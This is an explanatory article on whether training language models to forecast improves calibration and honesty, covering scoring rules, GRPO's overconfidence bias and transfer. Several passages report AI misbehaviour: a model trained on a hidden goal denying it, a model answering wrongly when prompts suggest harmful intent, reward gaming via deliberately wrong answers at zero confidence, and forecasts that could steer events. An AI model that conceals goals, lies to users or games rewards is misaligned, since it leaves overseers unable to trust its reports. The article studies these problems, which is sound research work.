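# Does training language models to forecast make them better calibrated and better at reasoning on other tasks?

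## Calibration, scoring rules and training on resolved questions

Developers can train a language model to forecast by asking it about events whose outcomes they already know and rewarding it for accurate probabilities. The question is whether this training also helps the model judge its own certainty on a chemistry problem or a trivia question, invent fewer answers, or reason better when the evidence is thin.

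### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it makes a hundred claims with 70% confidence, about seventy should come true. Discrimination is how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of the exact values. A model can have either without the other. In a made-up example, three models answer the same ten questions. All three get questions 1 to 5 right and questions 6 to 10 wrong, and they differ only in their confidence.

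| Questions | Answer | Constant | Inflated | Graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | right | 50% | 95% | 80% |
| 5 | right | 50% | 95% | 20% |
| 6 | wrong | 50% | 75% | 80% |
| 7 to 10 | wrong | 50% | 75% | 20% |
| ECE (lower is better) | | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.16 |

Constant gives 50% every time and is right half the time, so it is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help anyone decide which five answers to discard. The same is true of any model that always states its overall accuracy, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out.

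Inflated has the opposite problem. It gives every right answer more confidence than any wrong one, so a reader who knew to set a threshold between 75% and 95% could keep the right answers and drop the wrong ones. But none of its answers at 75% are right. Graded does fairly well on both measures. Four of its five answers at 80% are right, as is one of its five answers at 20%.

### ECE, AUROC and the Brier score

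Expected calibration error (ECE) puts a number on calibration. Researchers sort the answers into bins of similar confidence, take the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Inflated has two bins of five answers. Every answer in the 95% bin is right and every answer in the 75% bin is wrong, so the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.05 and 0.75. Its ECE is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.40.

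Researchers choose their own bins, so ECEs from different papers are not directly comparable. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) uses ten bins of equal width, while *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses ten bins with equal numbers of forecasts.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, explain it as a bet. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and bet that the right one carries the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins. Graded has five right and five wrong answers, which makes 25 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 16 of them, the two tie in 8, and the wrong answer is ahead in 1. Counting a tie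 as half a win, the AUROC is (16 + 4) ÷ 25 = 0.8. (Some papers print a formula that gives nothing for ties, *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) among them. Taken literally, it would put Constant at 0 instead of 0.5.)

Only the order of the confidences affects AUROC. A model that raises all its confidences by the same amount keeps the same AUROC, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes, and so does a model that lowers them all. Most language models are overconfident on hard questions, so if forecasting training only made a model less confident across the board, its ECE on a science exam would probably fall, but it would be no better at telling which of its answers are wrong. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* regards AUROC as the less useful measure for deployment, since users need confidence numbers that mean something. That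 is fair for users who read the numbers, but less so when a developer wants the model to abstain, that is, to decline to answer when its confidence falls below some threshold. Abstention reduces hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) only if wrong answers fall below the threshold more often than right ones, so no threshold would help Constant.

The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Graded's confidence is off by 0.2 on eight answers and by 0.8 on two, so its score is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) ÷ 10 = 0.16. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best score on average by reporting the probability it actually believes.

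The Brier score is the sum of a calibration term and a refinement term, and the refinement term reflects how well the confidence levels separate right answers from wrong ones. Constant and Inflated have similar scores, but Constant's 0.25 comes entirely from refinement and Inflated's 0.28 entirely from calibration. Relabelling can't improve Constant's score, but anyone with a record of Inflated's past answers could relabel 95% as 100% and 75% as 0%, which would reduce its Brier score to zero without the model learning anything.

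### The Brier score for free-form answers

On a yes/no question the Brier score needs only a probability p that the event will happen. A question such as "Who will be the next prime minister?" has no fixed list of outcomes to spread probabilities over. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, ask the model for a single guess y and a probability q that the guess is right, and score the pair like this:

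- 1 − (q − 1)² if the guess is right
- −q² if the guess is wrong

They derive it from the Brier score for several outcomes by assuming that the model puts zero probability on every answer it did not name. They acknowledge that this is not strictly true of a forecaster who is considering more than one answer.

Higher scores are better. The baseline is 0, which a model scores if it states a confidence of q = 0, whether its guess is right or wrong. At q = 0.9, a right guess scores 0.99 and a wrong one scores −0.81. At q = 0.3, the scores are 0.51 and −0.09. A guess made with total confidence scores 1 if right and −1 if wrong, which are the highest and lowest possible scores.

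On the usual binary Brier score, by contrast, lower is better. A perfect score is 0, the worst possible is 1, and a forecaster who always gives 50% gets 0.25. Some researchers reverse the binary score too, so that higher is better. Chandak and colleagues flip its sign for yes/no questions, so constant 50% forecasts score −0.25. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) uses one minus the Brier score as its training reward, which gives the same forecasts 0.75. A rise in the Brier score from 0.10 to 0.20 is therefore an improvement on the free-form scale but a decline on the usual binary one.

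The free-form score for each question is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between the model's confidence and that 1 or 0. Averaged over many questions, it is accuracy minus the ordinary Brier score of the confidences. Graded gets 0.5 − 0.16 = 0.34. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, arrived at the same quantity as a training reward for ordinary question answering. A free-form Brier score can therefore rise because the model gets more answers right, with no change in calibration. If a paper reports only this score, readers can't tell whether accuracy or calibration improved.

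### How forecasting training works

A model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed after training, so any event after its knowledge cutoff, the date of its last training text, is still in the future for the model. Developers can therefore train it to predict events from last year's news that happened after the cutoff, and score its answers immediately because the outcomes are already known.

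Chandak and colleagues generate forecasting questions from about 248,000 news articles. One language model writes up to three questions per article, each with its answer. A second model discards the questions that the article does not clearly settle, keeps the best of the rest, and rewrites any wording that gives the answer away. About 52,000 questions remain. One example is who will be confirmed as prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025 (the answer is Yulia Svyrydenko). Before rewriting, over 40% of the selected questions contained the answer in their text. A model trained on unfiltered questions got worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned shortcuts.

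The cutoff can be uncertain too. Chandak and colleagues train a model from the Qwen3 family, which has no official cutoff date, and the model's own outputs about the date are inconsistent. Some of the training questions may therefore concern events before its cutoff. *Do Your Own Research* avoids this problem. It draws 2,113 training questions from the prediction market Polymarket and uses only those whose forecast dates and outcomes come after the model's release.

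The model then receives a prompt with the question and up to five news passages, all published at least a month before the outcome. It writes its reasoning, or chain of thought, then a short answer and a probability. On a yes/no question, it gives only the probability.

The known outcome then determines the reward. For free-form questions, a small language model checks whether the answer matches the real one, and the formula above gives the score. Chandak and colleagues add one point for a right answer. With the free-form score alone, a right guess at 10% confidence scores 0.19 and a wrong one loses 0.01, which gives the model little incentive to attempt hard questions. In about 40% of its responses it wrote "Unknown" with a confidence near zero. The extra point cut that to about 4%. Since the point does not depend on the stated probability, it doesn't change the incentive to state an accurate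 one.

Other proper scoring rules can replace the Brier score. *Future-as-Label* (2026) uses the log score, the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. In theory every proper rule favours the same forecasts, but finite training does not fully reach them. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares five rules, holding the model, the questions and the amount of training fixed. Training with the Brier score gave the best discrimination, and training with the log score gave the lowest ECE.

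In most of this work, the last step updates the model's weights with a form of GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a reinforcement learning method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics. The model produces several answers to the same question (eight in Chandak et al.). GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then adjusts the weights to make above-average answers more likely and below-average answers less likely.

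The original form of GRPO also divides each result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This harms forecasts, as a second made-up example shows. Suppose an event has a true chance of 70%, and the model produces four forecasts, each rewarded with its negative Brier score.

| Forecast | Reward if it happens | Reward if it does not | Average push, no division | Average push, with division |
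|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.16 | −0.36 | +0.005 | −0.66 |
| 70% | −0.09 | −0.49 | +0.015 | −0.03 |
| 80% | −0.04 | −0.64 | +0.005 | +0.32 |
| 90% | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.025 | +0.38 |

A 90% forecast earns a reward 0.065 above the group's average if the event happens and 0.235 below it if not. Weighted by the 70% and 30% chances of those outcomes, this averages −0.025, so without dividing by the spread of the rewards, training moves the model away from 90%. But the rewards spread about three times as widely when the event doesn't happen (0.168 against 0.057). Dividing by the spread therefore shrinks the rare large penalty far more than the frequent small gain, and training then strengthens the 90% forecast more than any other.

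*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) found this effect in practice, with the log score as the reward. On synthetic data with known probabilities, standard GRPO pushed forecasts to the lowest or highest number available and gave an ECE of 0.239. Without the division, the ECE was 0.002, and accuracy was 0.75 either way. When they trained a language model to predict the results of gene-editing experiments, the ECE was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without. Turtel and colleagues saw the same tendency with the Brier score on Polymarket questions, where 39.3% of the forecasts from standard GRPO fell below 10% or above 90%, against 7.9% without the division. Chandak and colleagues leave the division out. Reports that reinforcement learning harmed or improved a model's calibration are therefore harder to interpret without knowing whether training used the division.

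### Four distances of transfer

Transfer is improvement on tasks that differ from the training tasks. It helps to distinguish four degrees of difference, because success at one does not guarantee success at the next.

1. New questions of the same kind. The events are new, and the format and general run of topics stay as they were. Chandak and colleagues test their model on 302 free-form questions about events from May to August 2025, written from five news outlets that supplied none of the training questions.

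2. Other kinds of forecasting question. The model still predicts events, but the answer format, the subject or the time span changes. A model that has practised on free-form news questions might face yes/no questions from a prediction market, or questions about events as far off as 2028.

3. Tasks that are not forecasts. Here the answer already exists, and the model knows it, can work it out, or cannot. Chandak and colleagues use SimpleQA (obscure facts), GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions) and MMLU-Pro (exam questions across many subjects), and report better calibration on them. The model still has to put a probability on its own answer, but its uncertainty now comes from gaps in its knowledge and slips in its reasoning, where before it came largely from a world that had not yet settled the matter.

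4. Honesty about the model's own beliefs and conduct. This covers whether the confidence a model writes down agrees with what its internal activations indicate, and whether it gives a true account of what moved its answer or of what it did during a task. Sarfati and colleagues test part of this by removing a news article that supported a forecast and checking whether the written reasoning changes along with the forecast. The Brier reward depends only on the answer and the probability, so a model can collect it in full while its reasoning leaves out the article that decided the matter.

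## Why forecasting has been proposed as training for calibrated and honest AI

Reinforcement learning has worked especially well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers with a proof checker or test cases. Most questions people ask a language model can't be checked this way. Developers can have people rate the answers instead, but the model then learns to write what raters like. If they compare the answers with expert opinion, the model can't learn to be right where the experts are wrong.

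Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, a University of Oxford thesis, places forecasting "in a gray zone of verifiability". Anyone can check a forecast, but only a few months after the model makes it, and the range of possible questions is much wider than in mathematics or programming. Lightning Rod's *how we built the number 1 ai forecaster*, a blog post from a company that trains forecasting models, extends the claim to any domain where events unfold over time.

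### The case for training on outcomes

The main attraction of forecasting is that the outcome doesn't depend on what anyone thought of the forecast. Suppose most commentators are sure that a government will fall by June, and a model puts the chance at 30%. A rater who follows the news would probably mark that answer down in March. If the government survives, the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.09, where lower is better, while a forecast of 95% would have scored 0.90. *Truthful AI* (2021), an early proposal for standards of truthfulness in AI, notes that the people who check an AI system's statements will not always know which ones are false, so the best they can do is penalise statements that are unacceptably likely to be false. Forecasting avoids this problem once a question resolves, because the checkers then know what happened.

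The model also can't earn its reward from memory, as it might on old exam questions, because the events happen after its knowledge cutoff. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) call for large-scale forecasting training in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, but they point out that using only such events greatly limits the available data. They suggest adding past events that the model recalls poorly, as well as counterfactual events. But a counterfactual event has no real outcome, so whoever writes it decides how it ends, and the reward again depends on someone's judgement.

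Proper scoring rules reward a model for reporting its uncertainty accurately. If a model gets one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, it should always guess, and it gains nothing by revealing that it is guessing. Under the free-form Brier score, an answer with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.09 on average if the model states 30% confidence, and -0.27 if it states 90%. When Chandak and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward, they found that rewarding accuracy alone made the model's average Brier score on their validation questions fall below the baseline of zero.

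Finally, the news supplies fresh forecasting questions every day, whereas any fixed set loses its value as newer models with later cutoffs are released. Chandak and colleagues prefer news to prediction markets partly for this reason, since people have to write market questions by hand. Market questions also cluster on a few topics. In ProphetArena, a forecasting benchmark that takes its questions from the market Kalshi, 81% are about sports. A model trained on them might learn a lot about sports but little about forecasting in general.

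### What advocates hope for beyond better forecasts

Turtel and colleagues claim only that training on outcomes "promises to extend model reasoning ability" to forecasting, which they consider an especially demanding domain. Chandak and colleagues argue that a strong forecaster has to reason about uncertainty, look for new information efficiently and update its beliefs as a Bayesian would, and that scaling up the training "may lead to emergent improvements in such capabilities". Outside forecasting, they measure only calibration, and they have become more careful in describing the results. In an earlier abstract, they stated that the training reduces hallucinations on SimpleQA. In the later paper, they report better calibration, which a developer could use to reduce hallucinations by having the model abstain.

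Another argument for forecasting systems is safety, since a system that only answers questions with probabilities does not need the power to act. Developers could cut it off from the internet, let it read but not write, and train it on one simple objective, forecast accuracy. People would still decide what to do with the answers. If the system forecast far better than any human, it could provide much of the benefit that people expect from a superhuman agent, at less risk.

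This depends on the system only answering questions, which may be hard to maintain because good forecasters look for information. Chandak and colleagues include information seeking among the skills they want, and they suggest in their blog post that forecasting could help researchers study search agents, among other subjects. A model that searches the web and runs code before making a forecast is already a kind of agent, although a developer can restrict its tools more tightly than those of a model that has to send emails or change files.

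The benefits are also disputed. *forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by a former top-ranked forecaster on the prediction market Manifold, argues that forecasting and prediction markets have not proven very useful, despite years of enthusiasm and funding. That record comes mainly from human forecasters, so it doesn't show how useful a much better forecaster would be. But if people have mostly ignored good probabilities so far, they may ignore better ones too.

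Another argument is that it would help if AI systems became good at judging what is true and what is likely to happen before they became good at, say, designing weapons. Very few people want an AI catastrophe, so if one happens, it may well be because someone misjudged the risk. Forecasting training would help produce that order if it improved a model's judgement more than its other abilities. This is in tension with the hope that forecasting training will improve reasoning in general, because the more it does so, the more it is likely to improve dangerous abilities as well.

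Some AI labs already help others do this training. Thinking Machines, which offers a model-training service, publishes instructions for reinforcement learning on forecasting questions. It also hosted *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a guest post with the forecasting company Mantic that describes training a model on roughly 10,000 questions about events after the model's knowledge cutoff. Neither describes how Thinking Machines trains its own models.

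### Calibration, truth-seeking and honesty

Arguments for forecasting training can slide from "calibrated" to "honest", which is a different property. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a post from Anthropic's AI safety fellowship programme, separates honesty from truth-seeking with an imaginary chatbot in 1543. The chatbot has learned from vast amounts of church text, and a user asks whether Copernicus is right that the Earth goes round the Sun. The post gives three possible responses:

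- **Dishonest.** The chatbot reasons that Copernicus is probably right, but that the user is a clergyman who will be angry to hear it. It answers that the theory is false.
- **Honest but not truth-seeking.** It reasons that the theory contradicts the Pope, so it believes the theory is false, and says so.
- **Honest and truth-seeking.** It reasons that astronomical observations are a better guide than the Pope. It answers that the theory might be true, depending on how well it predicts future observations.

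On this account, truth-seeking is a model's ability to use reasoning to challenge the beliefs it picked up in training. Honesty concerns only whether the model's statements match its beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are true. In the Anthropic study *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) describe an honest model as one whose text is "truthful to the best of its own knowledge". They count a statement as a lie if the model believes it to be false, whether or not the model intends to deceive anyone.

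*Truthful AI* puts the relationship more formally:

- A system is honest if, whenever it states S, it believes S.
- It is undeluded if, whenever it believes S, S is true.
- It is truthful if, whenever it states S, S is true.

A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful. The second chatbot is honest but deluded. (A system that believes nothing and says nothing passes all three tests, so developers have to ask for useful answers as well.)

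Calibration is separate from these because it describes a whole set of answers, so a model can be calibrated and still be badly wrong on any one of them. The second chatbot could give the Copernican theory a 5% chance and still be perfectly calibrated, as long as one in twenty of the claims it gave a 5% chance turned out to be true, and the Copernican theory could be one of those. *Truthful AI* lists good calibration as one feature of a broadly truthful system, alongside others such as not lying and not using true statements to mislead.

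Forecasting training mainly affects how well a model's beliefs match the world. It would lower the second chatbot's reward whenever church doctrine led it to a bad prediction, and the truth-seeking answer depends on predictions. The first chatbot already believes the right thing but lies because of who is asking. A proper scoring rule gives it an incentive to report its true beliefs on the questions that developers score, but nobody scores its conversation with the clergyman.

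Wang and colleagues collected multiple-choice questions that Claude Sonnet 3.7 answers correctly when the wording is neutral, but incorrectly when the wording implies that the user wants to cause harm. They selected the questions for this pattern and forced the model to answer when it might have refused, so the result does not show how often this happens. But a calibration test with neutral wording would not detect it. In another of their setups, a model trained to pursue a hidden goal denies having one. Forecasting questions are resolved by reported events, which would not show whether that denial is true.

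Advocates could reply that honesty may generalise too. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer honestly when prompts encouraged deception, using data unrelated to their tests. The average honesty rate rose from 27% to 52%, and to 65% when they added prompts that ask for honesty. They note that Anthropic already does similar training. But Wang and colleagues trained for honesty directly, so their result is weak evidence that rewarding accurate forecasts would have the same effect. Even on forecasting questions, a model's statements don't perfectly match its internals. Sarfati and colleagues got better-calibrated probabilities from a forecasting model's internal activations than from its written answers.

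*Truthful AI* gives a reason to train a system for honesty and also score it on outcomes. If developers reward a system for being honest but accidentally also reward it for making a particular false statement, it can get both rewards by coming to believe the statement. Scoring the system on outcomes penalizes false beliefs, at least about questions whose answers become known.

Truth-seeking may not be a single trait. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* lists seven ways a model can fail at it, including confirmation bias, repeating common wisdom and hiding conceptual confusion. When the researchers trained a model on one measure and tested it on others, the training had no benefit or made results worse about half the time. Training on forecasting questions with a Brier reward improved the forecasts and also made the model less likely to shape its answers around what people find acceptable.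 The post describes these results as preliminary, but they suggest that fixing one failing won't necessarily fix the others.

### Noisy outcomes, shortcuts and leaks

Outcomes are truthful but noisy training signals. The best forecast that a fair die will show a six is 1/6, but it never earns the maximum reward, while a forecast of 100% does on one roll in six. Levy tested how much this noise matters using grade-school maths problems whose answers lie between 25 and 75. One version of the training rewarded the right answer. Another treated the right answer as a percentage chance, drew a yes or no at random with that chance, and based the reward only on the draw. A third rewarded only the format of the model's answer. He ran the experiment twice, with different random draws. In one run, the model trained on draws ended up closer to the model trained on right answers. In the other, it ended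 up closer to the model rewarded only for format.

For his main forecasting experiment, Levy therefore used the current prices of 512 high-volume questions on Polymarket as the target. A small model with 1.5 billion parameters ended up closer to the market's probabilities than Claude Sonnet 3.5 was. But a market price is the pooled opinion of traders, so this approach loses forecasting's main attraction, a reward that does not depend on what people think.

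The better way to deal with noisy outcomes is to train on more data. Ordinary language-model training is noisy too, because a model that predicts the next word well is still penalized when the author made a typo, but these errors average out over many examples. Chandak and colleagues train directly on outcomes, with about a hundred times as many questions as Levy, and their model's forecasts improve.

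Having many training questions does not help if the model can earn reward without reasoning. Lee and colleagues consider this one of the main obstacles to forecasting training, and yes/no questions are especially prone to it because even a bad argument has a good chance of reaching the right answer. Scores in *Forecasting with RL*, instructions published by Thinking Machines, illustrate the problem. A forecaster that always answers 50% scores 0.750, where higher is better, and one that always gives the share of training questions that resolved yes scores 0.771. The trained model reached 0.848, so giving the same forecast every time can achieve about a fifth of its improvement over 50% forecasts.

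Leaked answers are a worse shortcut, and removing them from the question text isn't enough. Chandak and colleagues use fixed monthly snapshots of the news instead of live search engines, because publishers edit articles after publication and search rankings can reflect what later turned out to be important. Some leakage remains, since newspapers report certain events late and a forecaster may be "predicting" something that is already public. Careful data collection can reduce these problems, and free-form questions make lucky guesses rarer. Whatever a model does learn from a leak or a quirk of the question set is likely to help it only on similar questions, not on unrelated subjects such as chemistry.

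### Questions that never resolve

*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* points out that truth-seeking matters most in fields such as philosophy and conceptual research on AI alignment, where nothing verifies the answer. Forecasting training can't directly reward a model in these fields. It also covers only some questions about the future. Chandak and colleagues restrict their free-form questions to short answers, usually a name or a place, and leave out long written forecasts because it is unclear how to grade them. Distant questions are also excluded, since nobody can score a forecast about 2060 in time to train today's models.

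One response is for researchers to study which kinds of argument tend to produce accurate forecasts on questions that resolve within months. Human judges could then apply the findings to long-term forecasts. This works better if people can understand the findings. A finding such as "arguments from analogy tend to do badly" would help a judge, but a very long prompt that happens to work would not.

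Another option is to replace the missing outcome with a later judgement. A model could predict what experts will think in five years, or whether a user who follows its advice will regret it. Those questions resolve, but the reward still depends on opinion. A user may also be happy with bad advice because they never find out what they missed.

Developers can also check forecasts for consistency before the outcomes are known. The probabilities a model gives that an event will and will not happen, for instance, should add up to 100%. Levy notes that such checks can be gamed. For example, a model that answers 50% to every question would pass this one.

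### Forecasts that change the outcome

Lee and colleagues include self-fulfilling predictions among the challenges for AI forecasting. These predictions are a problem because a proper scoring rule rewards honest probabilities only if the forecast does not affect the event.

Suppose depositors read and trust a model's forecasts about their bank. If it publishes a 5% chance of failure, they stay calm and the chance is 5%. If it publishes 95%, they withdraw their money and the chance is 95%. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated and have an expected Brier score of 0.0475, so the score does not favor the forecast that makes the bank likely to survive. If a published forecast of 30% led to a 30% chance, its expected score would be much worse, at 0.21. A model that could influence events would therefore score best by making them predictable.

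Training on resolved questions avoids this incentive because the events are over before the model makes its forecasts. The incentive would return if developers trained a model on live forecasts that people read and act on. Models trained only on past events have a milder problem, since nobody read their training forecasts. Such a model may give a 70% chance of a medicine shortage, which is right only if hospitals don't see the forecast and order more.

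## What a scoring rule teaches and what could carry over

A short proof shows that the free-form Brier score is proper. The proof covers only the questions a model trains on, so any gain on other tasks must come from whatever the model learned in order to earn the reward.

### Why accurate confidence earns the most

Suppose a model's answer has a probability p of being right, and the model states a confidence of q. Multiplied out, the score is 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. The expected reward is therefore

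p(2q − q²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q = p and otherwise lowers the reward by the square of the gap between q and p. The model therefore does best by stating its true chance of being right, which gives an average reward of p².

Because the best expected reward is p², the model also does best by giving its most likely answer. If one candidate has a 50% chance of being correct and another has 30%, their best expected rewards are 0.25 and 0.09. Damani and colleagues prove this to rule out a way of cheating, in which a model gives an answer that is certain to be wrong, states 0% confidence, and is perfectly calibrated. Under the free-form Brier score this earns 0, less than any honest guess earns on average.

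With the log score, a model can sometimes score higher by deliberately giving a wrong answer at 0% confidence than by guessing honestly. Suppose the reward is one point for a right answer plus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, whether its answer was right or wrong. An honest guess with a 20% chance of being right then scores about −0.30 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% scores 0. The wrong answer scores higher than any honest guess with less than about a 65% chance of being right. Yes/no questions don't have this problem because the model gives only a probability and doesn't choose an answer.

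The probability p depends on the information the model has. A trivia question has a fixed answer, but a model that doesn't know it is still uncertain. The proof treats this uncertainty the same way as uncertainty about next month's election, so developers who want calibrated answers in chemistry could train on chemistry questions with the same reward.

But the proof applies only to the questions the model is rewarded on. Two models could both state accurate probabilities on every news question, while one also does so in chemistry and the other claims 100% confidence in all its chemistry answers. Forecasting training on news questions would reward both equally, so the scoring rule gives no reason to expect one rather than the other.

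### Why rewarding accuracy alone discourages abstention

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare language models to students taking an exam where a wrong answer and a blank both earn nothing, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right is worth making. They asked an open-weight model, DeepSeek-V3, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Under this scoring, a random date scores better on average than "I don't know" because it is right about once in 365 attempts.

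Most tests of language models give no credit for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found this in nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked. The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, but its grading scale may score "I don't know" lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

They propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions and taking off t ÷ (1 − t) points for each mistake. With a target of 90%, a mistake loses 9 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right would earn 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 on average, so the model should abstain. An answer with a 95% chance would earn 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5.

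The free-form Brier score is equivalent to taking this exam at every target from 0 to 1 and averaging the scores. Suppose that at target t a right answer earns 2(1 − t) points and a wrong answer loses 2t, which keeps the same ratio between the two. A model that answers when its confidence q is above the target and abstains otherwise will average 2q − q² if its answer is right and −q² if it is wrong, which is the free-form Brier score. Because the model states its confidence, developers who train with this score don't have to choose a target in advance and can decide later how much confidence an answer needs.

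### What the extra point for accuracy does

Chandak and colleagues add an extra point for a right answer, which makes the expected reward p + 2pq − q². This is still highest at q = p, but the model gains more from attempting a hard question. The table gives the expected reward when the model states its true chance of being right.

| Chance of being right | Accuracy alone | Brier alone | Accuracy + Brier |
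|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0525 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 1.71 |

The Brier score alone also rewards the model little for improving on hard questions. Raising its chance of a correct answer from 5% to 10% adds only 0.0075 to its expected score, compared with 0.0575 when a correct answer earns the extra point. A difference of 0.0075 is easily lost in noise, because training samples only a few answers to each question.

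Chandak and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter model on the full question set under each of the three rewards, and compared the results on 207 questions written from July 2025 articles in The Guardian. Rewarding accuracy alone left the free-form Brier score below zero. Rewarding the Brier score alone improved both accuracy and the Brier score, but about 40% of the model's answers were "Unknown", compared with 4% under the combined reward. The combined reward gave the highest accuracy of the three and about the same free-form Brier score as the Brier reward alone.

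That last result means that the combined reward worsened the ordinary Brier score, where lower is better. The free-form score is accuracy minus the ordinary Brier score, so if accuracy rises and the free-form score stays the same, the ordinary one must have risen too. This isn't necessarily a fault, because the ordinary score on its own favours a model that refuses to guess. An answer of "Unknown" at 0% confidence scores 0, the best possible, while a well-calibrated guess at 10% confidence averages 0.09.

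The extra point also partly undoes the remedy for hallucination. Abstaining still earns 0, but a guess made with 5% confidence now earns about twenty times as much on average as before, so the model learns to answer almost everything. A user who mainly wants to avoid false statements might prefer the model that wrote "Unknown" 40% of the time, provided those were mostly questions it would have got wrong. Chandak and colleagues discourage abstaining because a model has to try answers during training to discover which ones work. Developers can bring abstention back afterwards, for example by replacing any answer below 10% confidence with "I do not know".

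### Why dividing by the spread makes the score improper

In the earlier example of four forecasts, standard GRPO's division by the standard deviation made training favour 90% for an event with a 70% chance. A group of only two forecasts, 70% and 80%, with the same negative Brier score as the reward, shows why training doesn't stop at 90%.

| | Reward for 70% | Reward for 80% | 80% against the group average | After dividing |
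|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens (70% chance) | −0.09 | −0.04 | +0.025 | +1 |
| Event doesn't happen (30% chance) | −0.49 | −0.64 | −0.075 | −1 |
| Average push on 80% | | | −0.005 | +0.4 |

Before dividing by the standard deviation, the 80% forecast loses three times as much when the event doesn't happen as it gains when it does. That outweighs the higher chance of a gain, so training moves the model back towards 70%. The standard deviation of two numbers is their distance from the average, so dividing by it turns every gain into +1 and every loss into −1. The larger penalty disappears, and the 80% forecast gains 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average.

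The same thing happens if the two forecasts are 98% and 99%. The higher one gets +1 or −1 and gains 0.4 on average. The higher forecast scores better on average when the event is more likely than not, and the lower one does when it is less likely than not. Training therefore depends only on which side of 50% the true probability lies, and the forecasts drift toward 0% or 100%.

Larger groups behave similarly when their forecasts lie close together. Under any smooth proper scoring rule, raising a forecast slightly above 80% lowers the score four times as much when the event doesn't happen as it raises it when the event does. This ratio makes 80% the best forecast for an event with an 80% chance, but dividing by the spread of the group's scores cancels it.

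The division does little harm when the forecasts are widely scattered. Bereket and Leskovec estimated the push that GRPO gives to each possible forecast of an event with a 70% chance. The estimates were close to correct when the forecasts were spread evenly from 1% to 99%. Once the forecasts had gathered around 70%, the estimates became biased towards higher forecasts, and the bias grew as the forecasts rose. The pattern was much the same with the log score and the Brier score.

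Each event happens only once, so the 70% is the share of events that happen among questions that look alike to the model. The distortion builds up over many such questions. In mathematics, where developers first used GRPO, a given answer is always right or always wrong. The division then changes the size of the update but not its direction, which may be why the problem went unnoticed.

The division damages discrimination as well as calibration. In Bereket and Leskovec's synthetic data, it lowered the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.75, because events with a 55% chance and events with a 95% chance ended up with the same forecast. In the gene-editing task, the AUROC was 0.69 with the division and 0.72 without it. PPO and RLOO, two other reinforcement learning methods that don't divide, matched GRPO without the division on both tasks, so the problem isn't reinforcement learning in general. Chandak and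 colleagues leave the division out because it makes training less stable when the rewards in a group are nearly equal, but this also means their model avoids the bias. A model trained with the division would be more likely to carry overconfidence than calibration into other tasks.

### Four things a model could learn

With a sound reward and training method, a model could raise its forecasting score in at least four ways, possibly more than one at once. Each should lead to a different pattern of results on non-forecasting tasks.

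| What the model learns | Accuracy elsewhere | AUROC elsewhere | ECE elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| To state lower confidence everywhere | No change | No change | Better on hard tasks, worse on easy ones |
| To read its own knowledge better | Little change | Higher | Better on hard and easy tasks |
| To weigh evidence better | Higher where there is evidence to weigh | Probably higher on the same tasks | Probably better on the same tasks |
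| Facts and habits specific to news | No change, or lower if the habits misfire | No change | No change |

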